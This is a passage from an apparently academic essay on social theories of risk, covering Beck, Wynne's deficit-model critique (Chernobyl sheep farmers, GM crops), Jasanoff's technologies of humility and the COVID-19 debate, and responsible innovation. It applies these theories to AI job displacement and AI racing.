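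A more damaging objection is that harm still depends on class. Beck's best-known slogan is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He meant that air pollution reaches everyone, including the people who profit from it, which he called the boomerang effect. West German farmers, for example, raised their artificial fertiliser use from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare between 1951 and 1983. Their grain yields doubled, but intensive farming was also making their soil less fertile.

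Beck knew the evidence against his view and included much of it in the same chapter. Cheap housing tends to be near factories, unskilled workers are more likely to lose their jobs, and people with savings can move away. He replied that such escape routes would close as dangers spread, since rich and poor share the same water supply and air. But people who breathe the same air can still be exposed unequally, as the parents' complaint about averages implies. Beck later moderated his position. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* he describes climate change as both hierarchical and democratic, and his main question has become who has the power to divert danger onto others.

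This concession weakens Beck's political hopes, because the boomerang was supposed to give powerful people a reason to change course, and they lose that reason if the harm stays with the poor. Job displacement looks like such a case, because Beck counted unemployment among the risks that follow class, and an employer who saves on wages may never suffer from the result. An AI race that ended in catastrophe would harm the competitors too, but too late for them to change course. Beck saw the same problem with nuclear war, in which the boomerang strikes only once and leaves nobody to learn from it. Farmers, by contrast, can see their soil decline and use less fertiliser the next year.

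### Which AI harms fit

The STS researcher Jack Stilgoe applied Beck's phrase "organised irresponsibility" to AI in a conference contribution, *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (Stilgoe, 2024). He argues that people are imagining the risks of AI, and the responsibilities that go with them, in ways that serve a technoscientific elite. He objects to organisations, in Britain and elsewhere, that presume to know and take care of the public's concerns, and he criticises the new research communities around AI "safety" and "alignment". Stilgoe used the phrase again for a lecture at the University of York, *The organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (Stilgoe, 2024), but he does not seem to have published a paper of that name.

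Stilgoe's conference abstract uses "organised irresponsibility" only in its title. The problem it describes is closer to relations of definition, since he objects that a small group decides what counts as a risk and who should deal with it. He names a beneficiary, which is more than many critics do, but the abstract is too short to include evidence that this beneficiary chose the frame. He planned to draw on surveys and on his work for a BBC documentary about AI and existential risk. Surveys could show that the public worries about different things from the experts, but not whose interests led the experts to their view.

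Organised irresponsibility fits some AI harms much better than others. It describes the Uber crash poorly, because investigators could trace the crash to a decision by the company's engineers. Responsibility is harder to trace when software advises banks on loans. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds a problem of "many things" to the familiar problem that many people contribute to one result. One company may have collected the data, another trained the model and a third adapted it. A rejected applicant also cannot tell, without statistics on thousands of applications, whether the software treats people like her worse than others. Still, the bank chose to use the software, and a legislature could hold it responsible for every refusal, whoever built the model.

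Displacement can take either form. When a company replaces its call-centre staff with AI, the staff know who made the decision. But when a school-leaver can't find a first job because hundreds of employers are each hiring slightly fewer people, she is in the same position as the families in the valley. She cannot show which employer would have hired her, or that she would have found work if none of them had bought AI.

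The decision-makers in an AI race are easier to identify than those in the financial markets Beck describes. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and particular people in them decide when to train and release a model. Each of these people can say that a rival would go ahead anyway, and may be right, but they are few enough that they could at least try to reach an agreement, which millions of currency traders could not.

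Beck's pattern best fits the slow changes in culture and government that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If people come to rely on AI for news, company and advice, millions of users and many developers will each have contributed a little without choosing the outcome. Even the Japanese courts' rule would help little here. The judges could link pollution to a disease because doctors had already agreed on what the disease was.

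## Wynne: public concerns recast as questions of risk

Beck expected people to become critical once experts told them they were in danger, but many people in Britain kept opposing nuclear power, pesticides and later genetically modified (GM) crops after experts had told them there was little danger. This puzzled officials, and the usual explanation was that the public did not understand the science. Critics call this the deficit model, because it attributes opposition to something the public lacks. Wynne spent much of his career arguing that the model was wrong and trying to explain why officials kept returning to it.

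### Why the deficit model keeps coming back

In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), Wynne argues that when a technology involves risk, institutions call it a "risk issue" and assume that people's concerns about it are all about risk. Anyone who rejects the experts' conclusion then seems to have misunderstood the science, so officials try to inform people better. When people still object, officials look for something else that the public lacks, because they have not questioned their original assumption.

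A shopper might object to GM tomatoes because she sees no need for them and thinks a few seed companies already have too much power over farming. An official who believes the only question is whether the tomatoes are safe sends her a leaflet about safety. When she still objects, he may decide that she distrusts scientists, expects an impossible degree of certainty, or hasn't heard how GM crops could feed the hungry, and send her another leaflet. She could believe everything the leaflets say about safety and still object, because her concerns are about need and corporate power.

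*Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (Wynne, 2006) includes all these diagnoses in a list of five versions of the deficit model drawn from public debate since about 1990. One came from Robert May, a chief scientific adviser to the UK government, who wrote that people had come to expect a life free of risk and that schools made science look more certain than it is. In 2000, a House of Lords committee explicitly abandoned the original version and recommended dialogue with the public, but Wynne thinks officials and scientists kept replacing it with new ones.

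The step from treating an issue as only about risk to thinking critics are ignorant is less automatic than Wynne sometimes suggests. Two people can agree that a crop has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing harm and disagree about whether to accept it. An official who concludes that the objector has misunderstood something must also assume that the science settles what to do. Wynne says in the 2006 article that scientific institutions do assume this. His argument therefore needs both the assumption that the issue is only about risk and the assumption that science settles what to do. An official who gave up only the second could treat GM crops purely as a risk and still respect people who opposed them.

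Wynne's best explanation for why the first assumption persists is administrative, and it doesn't require anyone to intend the result. When a company applies for permission to sell a product, regulators take the application itself as a sign that the product would benefit society, so they examine only the possible harm. Other concerns about GM crops had to fit around this procedure. Officials treated the worry about "playing God" as a private matter that shoppers could settle by reading labels, passed the worry that scientists were exaggerating their control over nature back to the risk assessors, and mostly ignored complaints that the crops had no benefits. Wynne also suggests that institutions keep using the deficit model because they feel insecure about their authority, but he infers this from how often they return to it and has no direct evidence.

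Wynne's argument gives the causal version of the framing critique a more plausible form. On his account, officials can take a question about purpose for a mistake about safety and respond to the mistake. They don't have to silence anyone, so the argument is consistent with what happened in East Liverpool, where talk of risk did not silence the incinerator's opponents.

Wynne argues that every citizen is qualified to help decide what the public issue is, and so which questions experts should answer. He defends this claim against Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Darrin Durant, among others. He accepts that scientists know more about questions within their training, such as how likely a reactor is to explode, and he does not conclude that lay people should do the experts' work.

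### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Wynne's best-known evidence comes from the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, where rain brought down radioactive caesium from Chernobyl in May 1986. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on in-depth interviews with hill farmers who had received a great deal of scientific advice about the fallout. Scientists and ministers first said its effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including about 500 Cumbrian farms, and said the ban would last about three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely, and about 150 of the farms were still restricted when Wynne wrote the paper.

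The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. On clay, lambs would have eaten contaminated grass only once. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil into the grass, then into the sheep, and back into the soil. The levels did not fall, and farmers who followed the official advice to keep their lambs until they fell missed the deadline for compensation.

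Any hill farmer could have pointed out the mistakes in some of the advice. Scientists told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there is so little of it that a full flock would soon have stripped it. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, which they won't eat. Scientists also tested whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would reduce contamination, fencing sheep into small plots to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

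The most revealing disagreement was about where the caesium had come from. The area that stayed contaminated was close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale. Scientists had a good test for the source, based on two radioactive forms of caesium. One decays much faster than the other, so the ratio of the slower-decaying form to the faster one rises with age. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The scientists said the deposits matched Chernobyl and Sellafield was not to blame.

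Many farmers did not believe them. When the interviewers asked why, farmers often talked about the 1957 fire and the secrecy that followed it. The interviewers at first thought this did not answer the question, but then realised that it did. The nuclear authorities had misled people before, so the farmers gave little weight to the authorities' new assurances. The farmers had no financial reason to blame Sellafield, since a longer history of contamination would have made their lambs even harder to sell. Scientists later acknowledged that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. This showed that the scientists had been too confident, but not that the farmers who blamed Sellafield for most of the caesium were right.

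Wynne does not say how many interviews his account draws on, and the farmers he quotes may have been more articulate or more suspicious than their neighbours. He also admits that some of them probably expected more of science in an emergency than it could deliver. More importantly, the case only partly fits his general argument, because the farmers and the scientists disagreed mostly about facts, such as how long the contamination would last and where it came from. The Cumbrian case is good evidence that experts can ignore useful knowledge and that people judge a claim by the record of whoever makes it, but weaker evidence that people who object to a technology are asking about something other than danger.

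### What people asked about GM crops

A study of public views on GM crops provides better evidence on that point, because participants were free to say what the issue was. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) describe the project, known as PABE and funded by the European Commission, in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. Between 1998 and 1999, researchers in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain recruited 55 focus groups, 11 in each country, and held 70 two-hour discussions. Each group had 6 to 11 members, none directly involved in the GM controversy. Except in Germany, the researchers told recruits only that they would talk about changes in food. For the first half-hour, the moderator asked about farming and food in general and did not mention genetic modification. The moderator then introduced the term, a short definition, some examples of GM crops, and finally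 three typical arguments, from a regulator, a company and an environmental group. Each national team also interviewed at least 20 people from companies, ministries, laboratories and campaign groups about what they thought the public believed.

Marris and colleagues (2002) list twelve questions that participants kept raising. Some were about need and benefit, including why these crops were needed and who gained from them. Others were about control, including who had decided to develop the crops, why nobody had told the participants before the crops reached the shops, and whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies. Participants also wanted to know who had assessed the risks, what would happen if something unforeseen went wrong, and who would be responsible. The researchers had expected clear differences between countries and between the contrasting groups they had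 chosen, but found much the same arguments everywhere.

The list supports Wynne, but it does not show that people were uninterested in risk, since five of the twelve questions are about possible harm and what anyone would do about it. A regulator with a broad view of the job could answer those five within a risk assessment. But an assessor could not answer the questions about need, benefit and who decided, even with perfect data.

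Participants knew little about genetics. They argued mostly from what they knew about institutions, along with some everyday knowledge, such as that bees fly from field to field and that people don't always follow rules. Their favourite example was BSE, or mad-cow disease. British authorities had maintained for years that beef was safe, until it emerged in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Officials tended to think that this one scandal had destroyed trust. Participants thought it was typical and, as Marris reports, put it alongside asbestos, pesticides and blood contaminated with HIV. They blamed institutions for claiming they could foresee everything, rather than for failing to do so, and expected them to make the same claim about GM crops.

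Participants' views of GM medicines provide a rough comparison, since the technique is similar but the institutions are different. Participants were more favourable to the medicines. Marris explains this partly by noting that medicines come with leaflets listing side effects, that patients can ask a doctor and refuse the treatment, and that the people who take the risk also get the benefit. Participants even cited drugs that regulators had withdrawn as proof that the system worked. But the comparison does not isolate trust in institutions, because a medicine usually also does more good than a new kind of tomato.

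*Biotechnology and the European public*, by Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues, reported the same contrast in a large survey from November 1999, with widespread opposition to GM food in much of Europe alongside support for medical uses. They concluded that people will not accept the risks of a biotechnology if they see real moral difficulties or no benefit in it. This conclusion gives more weight to usefulness than to the record of institutions, but it also implies that better information about safety would not be enough to win acceptance.

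Outside Europe, *Public perceptions of plant biotechnology*, a focus group study in central Michigan, found similar concerns among researchers, environmentalists, students and farmers. Even participants who generally supported the technology raised questions of choice, control, fairness and trust.

### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government sponsored a much larger exercise, a public debate called GM Nation?, before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. People held hundreds of local meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. Most respondents were hostile or uneasy, and many people said they distrusted both the government and the biotechnology companies.

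Critics objected that the participants were not a representative sample of the British public. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so people with strong views were more likely to take part, and campaigners could encourage their supporters to do so. This is a serious objection to treating the results as a referendum, because even if 90 per cent of 37,000 volunteers oppose a crop, the figure for the whole country could be well under half.

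The organisers had foreseen the problem and separately recruited 77 people who were not already involved. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out about the subject, and then met again. They were less hostile than the volunteers and readier to see possible benefits, but they generally became more cautious as they learned more. The simplest version of the deficit model predicts the opposite. However, 77 people are too few to settle the matter, and it is hard to know how much their growing caution depended on what they happened to read.

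The self-selection matters less if one wants to know which questions people ask, since an unrepresentative group can still raise good ones. But the government had commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics to run alongside the debate, a division Wynne would object to. Someone who asks whether anyone has looked for long-term effects, and who would pay for them, is asking about science, money and politics at once, and the people running each of the three exercises could leave part of her question to the others.

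### Why trust is part of the issue

Wynne thinks people's distrust cannot be separated from their view of a risk, though psychologists and officials have often treated it as distorting that view. Most people can't check a reactor or a crop for themselves and depend on those in charge of it, so when they worry about the risk, they are also worrying about that dependence. He considers this worry rational.

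If two chemical plants have the same design, an engineer who calculates the chance of a leak from the design alone will get the same figure for both. But if one plant's owner was once caught falsifying safety records, a neighbour who expects more leaks there is using evidence that the engineer left out. The Uber crash is a real example, since an estimate that assumed a working emergency brake would have been wrong.

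The institution's record matters even more under what Stirling calls ignorance. Wynne reports that people often worry about effects that scientists can't describe in advance. They want institutions to admit the limits of their knowledge, plan for surprises, and give the public a say in the technology's purposes. The worry doesn't usually make them want to stop the technology. An official who repeats that the assessed risks are low has not addressed the worry, and may look as if he is hiding something.

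Wynne makes a similar point about people who seem to demand zero risk. A parent who would let a careful babysitter use her own judgement may forbid a careless one to leave the house. The parent knows that accidents can still happen, but wants to leave less to the discretion of someone they distrust.

On this view, an institution can't win trust with better publicity alone. Marris and colleagues recommend that institutions admit past errors, explain how they have weighed different interests, and impose heavy penalties for fraud and mismanagement. Wynne thought British policy was moving in another direction. In its ten-year plan for science, published in 2004, the government promised public debate early in research, so that scepticism would not hold technologies back later. But the debates were to be about ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts, and the government did not invite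 anyone to question the purpose of the research.

Past behaviour is still imperfect evidence. People remember scandals better than uneventful years, and an authority that misled them about one thing may be right about the next. About half the caesium in Cumbria did come from Chernobyl, whatever the nuclear authorities had concealed in 1957. The focus groups also generalised from beef to crops, which is reasonable if the same ministry, with the same incentives, is responsible for both, and less so otherwise. Wynne shows that distrust can be a sensible response to experience, but a distrustful person's estimate of the danger may still be inaccurate.

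### Error, numbers and interpretation

Some opposition does rest on factual mistakes. In European surveys of the 1990s, more than 30 per cent of people seemed to believe that GM tomatoes contain genes but ordinary tomatoes do not. Wynne has always accepted that the public is ignorant of much science, but he denies that this ignorance causes mistrust. Marris and colleagues more carefully say that participants' concerns were "not, in the main" based on false beliefs about GM crops. This is consistent with some people changing their minds if they knew more.

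The combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) is a hard case for Wynne. In the 2006 article he names it alongside GM crops as an example where people worried less about predicted effects than about how institutions promoted the product. Distrust left over from BSE may well have made British parents more suspicious. But many of them refused the vaccine because they had heard the false claim that it caused autism, and some unvaccinated children caught measles as a result. These parents needed to know that the claim was false, even if they also had good reasons to distrust the health department. Officials would be wrong to stop correcting such errors out of wariness of the deficit model.

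Another limitation is that focus groups can't show how common a view is. The 55 groups included a few hundred people, chosen for variety and not as a statistical sample. Marris and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that one can stop recruiting when new groups no longer add much. That is a sensible way to collect arguments, but finding out how many people hold each one, and how strongly, requires surveys. Surveys have the drawback Wynne identifies, that asking people how risky GM food is won't reveal that someone cares more about who owns the seeds.

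The similarity between the PABE groups is also less striking given that all five teams used much the same script and had drawn their themes largely from an earlier British study with similar findings. Moderators also presented arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental group, which all but prompted participants to talk about institutions. But they did so only in the last half-hour, and the Michigan study suggests that the concerns were not peculiar to one team's method.

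The remaining problem is that Wynne interprets the public too. He criticises institutions for imposing a meaning on what people say, but he had to decide that a farmer's story about 1957 was an answer to a question about caesium. He decided well in that case. Elsewhere he writes that public concerns about risk are "always also" concerns about social relations. If that is true by definition, no interview could count against it. Even a woman who said she was simply afraid of getting ill would be treated as evidence for the theory, and Wynne would be imposing a meaning on her words, as he accuses officials of doing. Marris and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that researchers show their interpretations to the kinds of people they claim to describe.

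A more direct check would be to ask people what they would think if the danger were absent. The shopper who dislikes the power of seed companies would still object to a tomato she knew to be harmless, while most of the parents who refused MMR would presumably have accepted a vaccine they knew to be safe. Researchers could similarly ask workers who oppose automating their office whether they would still object if everyone kept their job and pay. Forecasting job losses could not resolve the complaint of those who said yes.

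## Jasanoff: predictive methods and their limits

In a 2003 paper, Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, uses the term "technologies of hubris" for the predictive methods officials use to make decisions, such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling. A "technology" here is an organised way of working and need not involve a machine. She argues that governments developed these methods partly to reassure the public and keep science and industry moving, and that officials rely on them even where the future is highly uncertain.

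### Three limits of prediction

Jasanoff first objects that analysts who use these methods concentrate on what they know and become overconfident about the rest. Well-defined, short-term dangers get more attention than vague, distant ones, and a technically skilful assessment looks complete even when it isn't. For example, regulators saw no need for information about the long-term effects of many chemicals, so they did not make companies produce it. They discovered how little they knew only after disasters had exposed people to dioxin and other poisons. This criticism does not fit climate modelling well, because modellers warned of a slow, distant danger while many politicians preferred to think about nearer ones.

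Prediction can also pre-empt political discussion, because experts make choices about values during technical work. To set a limit on a factory's fumes, assessors may have to define the "maximally-exposed person", roughly the neighbour who breathes in the most. If they assume she is at home all day, their estimate of her exposure will be twice as high as if they assume twelve hours. The choice depends partly on whom the limit ought to protect, such as people too ill to leave the house. But most people see only the final limit, and a resident who disagrees with it has to argue in toxicological terms. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing its assumptions, though few residents will have the time or training to check them.

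The remaining limit is that experts struggle to take in challenges to their starting assumptions. One of Jasanoff's examples is testing chemicals one at a time, which toxicologists refined but did not abandon. A practical reason is that 100 chemicals make 4,950 pairs, without counting larger combinations. However, when regulators ignore combinations because they are too messy to analyse, they in effect treat the combined danger as zero.

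Jasanoff's other example is the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a US-designed chemical plant killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded by improving its internal accounting and risk communication. According to Jasanoff, nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a technology moves between countries with very different industrial cultures. A plant that is safe with experienced operators and strict inspectors may be dangerous without them. She gives Bhopal only a few sentences and doesn't consider whether the reforms prevented other accidents, so the case shows that the lessons were incomplete but not that they were useless.

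### Four questions

Jasanoff proposes "technologies of humility" to complement prediction. Toxicologists would still measure how harmful a chemical is, but officials, experts and citizens would also discuss framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning, ideally from the early stages of research.

The question about framing is what the purpose is. Someone who believes that violence is genetic, for instance, may not look for social causes that a government could change. Jasanoff observes that few governments have a systematic way to revise their initial frame, even though people will almost unavoidably disagree about it when the facts are uncertain.

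Risk assessors usually judge who is vulnerable by sorting people into groups according to physical and biological traits. Two widows of the same age and health would count as equally at risk in a heatwave, even if one has neighbours who check on her and the other knows nobody. Jasanoff wants assessments to include such social ties, along with people's history and where they live. She also wants people to help analyse their own vulnerability instead of appearing only as statistics.

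Distribution is about who benefits. Governments had tried to consider this and mostly given up. European officials briefly debated adding a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, an assessment of its social and economic effects, but dropped the idea. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Campaigners raised the question anyway in 1998, when a small cotton seed company patented a way of making crops produce sterile seed, which would have forced farmers to buy new seed every year. When rumours spread that Monsanto would acquire the company, an activist group named the technique the "Terminator" and ran a worldwide campaign that made Monsanto back down. Jasanoff thinks the campaign did a job that official bodies had failed to do. It also shows that people with a memorable slogan and a well-known opponent can ask who benefits without an official procedure.

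On learning, Jasanoff asks how anyone can know. People often agree that a policy failed but disagree about why, and those in power may see a different cause from those without it. She wants societies to compare these explanations instead of searching for a single cause. The question about learning is the hardest of the four to turn into a procedure, because officials eventually have to act on one explanation.

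### Why participation is not enough

Jasanoff thinks that opening expert committees to the public should be standard practice, but she also lists several ways public participation can go wrong. People may lack the knowledge or money to use a formal procedure, or the procedure may begin after officials have ruled out the alternatives. If it allows only arguments about risk, it may exclude the objections that most need to be heard.

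Openness can also harden a conflict. In 1997 the EPA set a strict limit on fine particles in the air, relying heavily on a Harvard study of six cities. The next year Senator Richard Shelby added to a spending bill a clause requiring public access to data from publicly funded research. His immediate aim was to obtain the Harvard data. Jasanoff treats the clause as a case of participation becoming a way to fight scientific findings on political grounds. But honest critics also need a study's data to check it, so it is difficult to stop this kind of obstruction without hindering them too.

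Jasanoff wants people to argue about values openly instead of having to disguise those arguments as disputes over data. She hopes that scattered private knowledge can then become part of a dependable "civic epistemology", her term for how a political culture tests and accepts knowledge claims. She predicts that participation organised around the four questions will lead to richer discussion rather than hardened positions. The paper gives no example of people trying this, and she admits that her ideas have "untested force" and may be too weak to change institutions.

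### The dispute over COVID-19

The pandemic was something like a test. In *Humility in Pandemic Times*, which opened a *Boston Review* forum in late 2021, Jasanoff asked why a crisis that experts had predicted for decades still caught the United States unprepared. As the IMF's *Metrics upended* (2021) recounts, the 2019 Global Health Security Index had used more than a hundred questions to rank countries' preparedness, and put the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Two years into the pandemic, the United States had the highest death toll in the world, and it also compared poorly with other countries after adjusting for population. The Harvard Kennedy School, describing a comparative study that Jasanoff helped to lead, reports that the United States had almost 2,000 times as many cases per million people as Taiwan.

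The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, replying in Boston Review, noted that the index had no variables for political polarisation, trust or inequality. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, says it was never meant to address governance and culture. If he is right, the index was limited but not necessarily wrong, and the hubris was in reading it as a forecast.

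Some researchers think the remedy is better measurement. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* accepts that the standard scores did not predict how countries fared, and recommends new tools that capture coordination and decision-making. If these work, Jasanoff has overstated how poorly analysts absorb challenges from outside their frame. But analysts would still be responding by adding another score, and a score for public trust does not measure whether the government deserves that trust.

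Pamuk's main objection is that humility can excuse ignorance that somebody chose. Influential early models of the pandemic, from Imperial College London and the University of Washington, covered short-term health outcomes but left out domestic violence, delayed treatment for other diseases and the effects of isolation, all of which researchers could have studied. An official who answers criticism by citing the limits of science may be hiding a decision not to do the research.

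In *Final Response*, Jasanoff replied that she meant humility as a collective practice built into institutions, not a personal attitude. She agreed that people choose which knowledge to pursue, and complained that health experts kept trying to fill gaps in biology when the gap was in their understanding of politics. She and Pamuk therefore largely agree about what went wrong. Pamuk's warning still applies to the 2003 paper, which groups the unknown with the uncontrollable and so makes it easy to confuse what nobody could have learned with what nobody tried to learn. When asking the question about learning, it would also be useful to ask who could have filled each gap and why they didn't.

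The sociologist Jana Bacevic drew a different diagnosis from the break-up of Yugoslavia. In her reply, she wrote that a few people had foreseen that war was possible, but that people could not imagine a future that required them to act in the present. In *What can we (not) know about the future*, Bacevic (2026) develops this into a proposal for forecasters, who tend to assume that their present concepts will continue to fit the world. She suggests that they build "apophatic" questions into their work. The word comes from theology and refers to describing something through what one cannot say about it. Her proposal is one of the few attempts to turn humility into a routine that forecasters could follow.

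### Conflicting values, delay and formality

In *Reaping What We Sow*, the epidemiologist Jay Kaufman argues that the problem was disagreement among Americans about how much they owed one another, not overconfidence. He points out that humbler officials were not the reason Taiwan and New Zealand controlled the virus. Both are island nations, which must have helped. In his view, the governors of Florida and Texas understood the evidence when they stopped cities and schools from requiring masks, but had other priorities.

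Kaufman asks whether a society should maximize average wellbeing or protect people from falling below some critical level. Suppose one policy gives a town an average wellbeing score of 70 but leaves its poorest residents at 20, while another gives an average of 60 and leaves the poorest at 40. Answering Jasanoff's questions would show who gains and who loses under each policy, but her questions don't include a rule for choosing between them. She could fairly reply that cost-benefit analysts have a rule only because they decided in advance how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. That is a good reason to debate the weights in public, but residents who still disagree after the debate will have to vote or let someone decide for them.

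Kaufman quotes Jasanoff as saying of earlier American failures that "we embraced preparedness when we should have opted for precaution". But precaution doesn't supply the missing rule either, because in the pandemic people could appeal to it both for closing schools and for keeping them open. According to The New Atlantis, two critics, the ethicist Zeb Jamrozik and the medical professor Jay Bhattacharya, say that governments invoked precaution against the virus while ignoring the dangers of shutdowns. If governments had asked Jasanoff's question about who will be hurt, they would at least have had to consider both kinds of harm.

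Asking Jasanoff's questions takes time. If infections double every three days, there will be 128 times as many after three weeks of consultation. Her best defence is that governments had decades to hold these discussions before the virus arrived, and she wants them to start early. For a slow process such as approving a new crop, a few months of discussion may do little harm. When a danger is new and fast, officials will have to act first and ask her questions afterwards, when some of the harm may be irreversible.

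Officials can also ask the questions and ignore the answers. Jasanoff says that governments often use ethics committees to reassure the public at the end of a process, when little can change. In *Repairing Relations With Science*, Ottinger (2026) describes air-quality officials in the San Francisco Bay Area who promised a "community-driven process" for carrying out a state law. They praised local activists' expertise and invited critics of the law to speak at the opening meeting. One of them, Brian Butler, said on the panel that he doubted the officials' efforts would bring progress towards environmental justice. Officials can invite a critic to speak and still carry on as planned, though Butler's doubts do not prove that this process was empty.

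*The Lives of Others*, by Alexandre White, describes a much older and clearer case, an 1866 international cholera conference at which France proposed stopping all ships to and from Arabian ports. Pilgrims in Mecca would have had to stay or cross the desert, where many would probably have died. Muslim delegates said so, and added that nobody would impose such a policy on Europeans. The conference approved the measure anyway, though no epidemic came that year and nobody enforced it. White attributes such failures to a Western belief in superiority rather than to hubris in general. The Muslim delegates had asked who would be hurt and who would benefit, and they lost because they lacked the votes. Jasanoff's 2003 paper does not say who should have the power to stop a project when the answers are bad, and without that power her questions can become a formality.

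### Jasanoff on AI

Jasanoff's statements about AI are mostly about government and citizenship. In the abstract the Holberg Prize published for her 2023 keynote lecture on self, sovereignty and scale in the age of AI, she puts generative AI alongside climate change, genome editing and the threat of nuclear conflict, and says that political theorists have been slow to consider what these developments mean for states and citizens. She proposes that the world has entered a new era of globalism, defined by the circulation of knowledge rather than, as in an earlier era, by an imagined class struggle across borders. In the abstract of a lecture for the American Philosophical Society, she writes that technologies for managing data, genes and climate can regulate people's lives, and links recent retreats from democracy to developments in science and technology.

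These statements are brief and treat AI as one of several technologies that change who governs whom. Jasanoff developed her four questions for chemicals and biotechnology, so asking who benefits when an office automates extends her framework to a new case.

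## Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation as alternatives to risk management

Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation both respond to a problem of timing, and both try to build questions like Jasanoff's into the everyday running of research. Anticipatory governance developed around nanotechnology in the United States. Part of the origin of responsible innovation was a British experiment in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

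### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its effects to say what they should change. Once the effects are obvious, homes, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A town council in 1905 could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law, but its members could not have foreseen the suburbs and the out-of-town shops. By 1965, when the council could see these effects, half the town drove to work and a ban would have been much harder to impose.

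Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this dilemma. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct later at a reasonable cost.

The dilemma is less strict than it sounds. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about AI racing three years before ChatGPT was released, so at least some effects are visible early. Governments also phased out ozone-depleting chemicals after whole industries had come to rely on them, although the availability of substitutes helped.

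With AI, the software may be the easiest part to change. A publisher can switch translation programs in an afternoon, but if it has dismissed its translators and students have stopped training for the job, going back to human translation will take years. The time to ask questions about displacement may therefore be when an employer reorganises the work, which can come long after a developer has trained the model. That would give people more time than the dilemma suggests, but they would have to ask in thousands of workplaces instead of a few laboratories.

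### Foresight, engagement and integration

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, has done the most to develop anticipatory governance. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Anticipatory governance has three components.

Foresight means thinking through several plausible futures without relying on any one of them. A hospital might write one scenario in which software reads all the routine scans and another in which insurers refuse to cover the software's mistakes. It could then ask which staff it would regret having lost in each, without estimating how likely either scenario is. However, advocates of anticipation have often been vague about what makes a scenario good, and a hospital whose scenarios omit what actually happens will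 be no better prepared than one that made a poor forecast.

Engagement brings people outside the laboratory into the discussion before others make the main decisions for them. In 2008, Guston and his colleagues held a citizens' forum at six US sites on technologies for enhancing human abilities, few of which were on the market yet. Integration means that social scientists and others work alongside researchers and raise wider questions during the research. For example, a social scientist who spends several months in a chemistry laboratory might ask a student why she uses a toxic solvent, and learn that the group inherited the recipe and has never tried another.

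Guston wants foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social and natural science to work together, since citizens need scenarios to discuss and scientists need to hear what the citizens said. He replies to critics who thought anticipatory governance was too close to nanotechnology, which is rather indistinct; to a public that knows almost nothing about nanotechnology; and to science, whose hubris it might come to share. AI is at least as indistinct, since the term covers both spam filters and chatbots, but the second criticism has less force because so many people now use AI. The third is more serious, because a social scientist who depends on a laboratory's goodwill may find it easier to ask which solvents it uses than whether it should exist. Guston claims only that hearing from people who used to be excluded can push technology in a more humane direction, and says it may not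 be a complete solution.

### The four dimensions of responsible innovation

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) wrote *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* for the UK Research Councils, which distribute public money for science. They define responsible innovation as looking after the future by taking collective care of science and innovation now, and give it four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

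Suppose a team is developing a hearing aid that can record conversations. Anticipation means asking what would happen if, for example, employers started demanding the recordings. Reflexivity requires the engineers to examine their own assumptions, such as the belief that users want recordings. Inclusion means talking to deaf people and to the people whose voices the device would store. Responsiveness is the ability to act on what they learn, perhaps by dropping the recorder. A conventional risk assessor could have estimated the likelihood and harm of a leak without anyone asking what the recorder was for.

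Stilgoe and colleagues insist that the dimensions belong together. If the team holds a dozen public meetings after it has ordered the parts, it has included people but can't respond to them. Stilgoe and colleagues also want responsiveness to cover the purposes of research, not only its products, and this is where their framework could go furthest beyond risk management.

### A hose, a balloon and two bathtubs of water

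They had a chance to try it on a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by throwing particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. SPICE was to investigate whether people could do something similar on purpose. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol led the project, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) provided most of the money.

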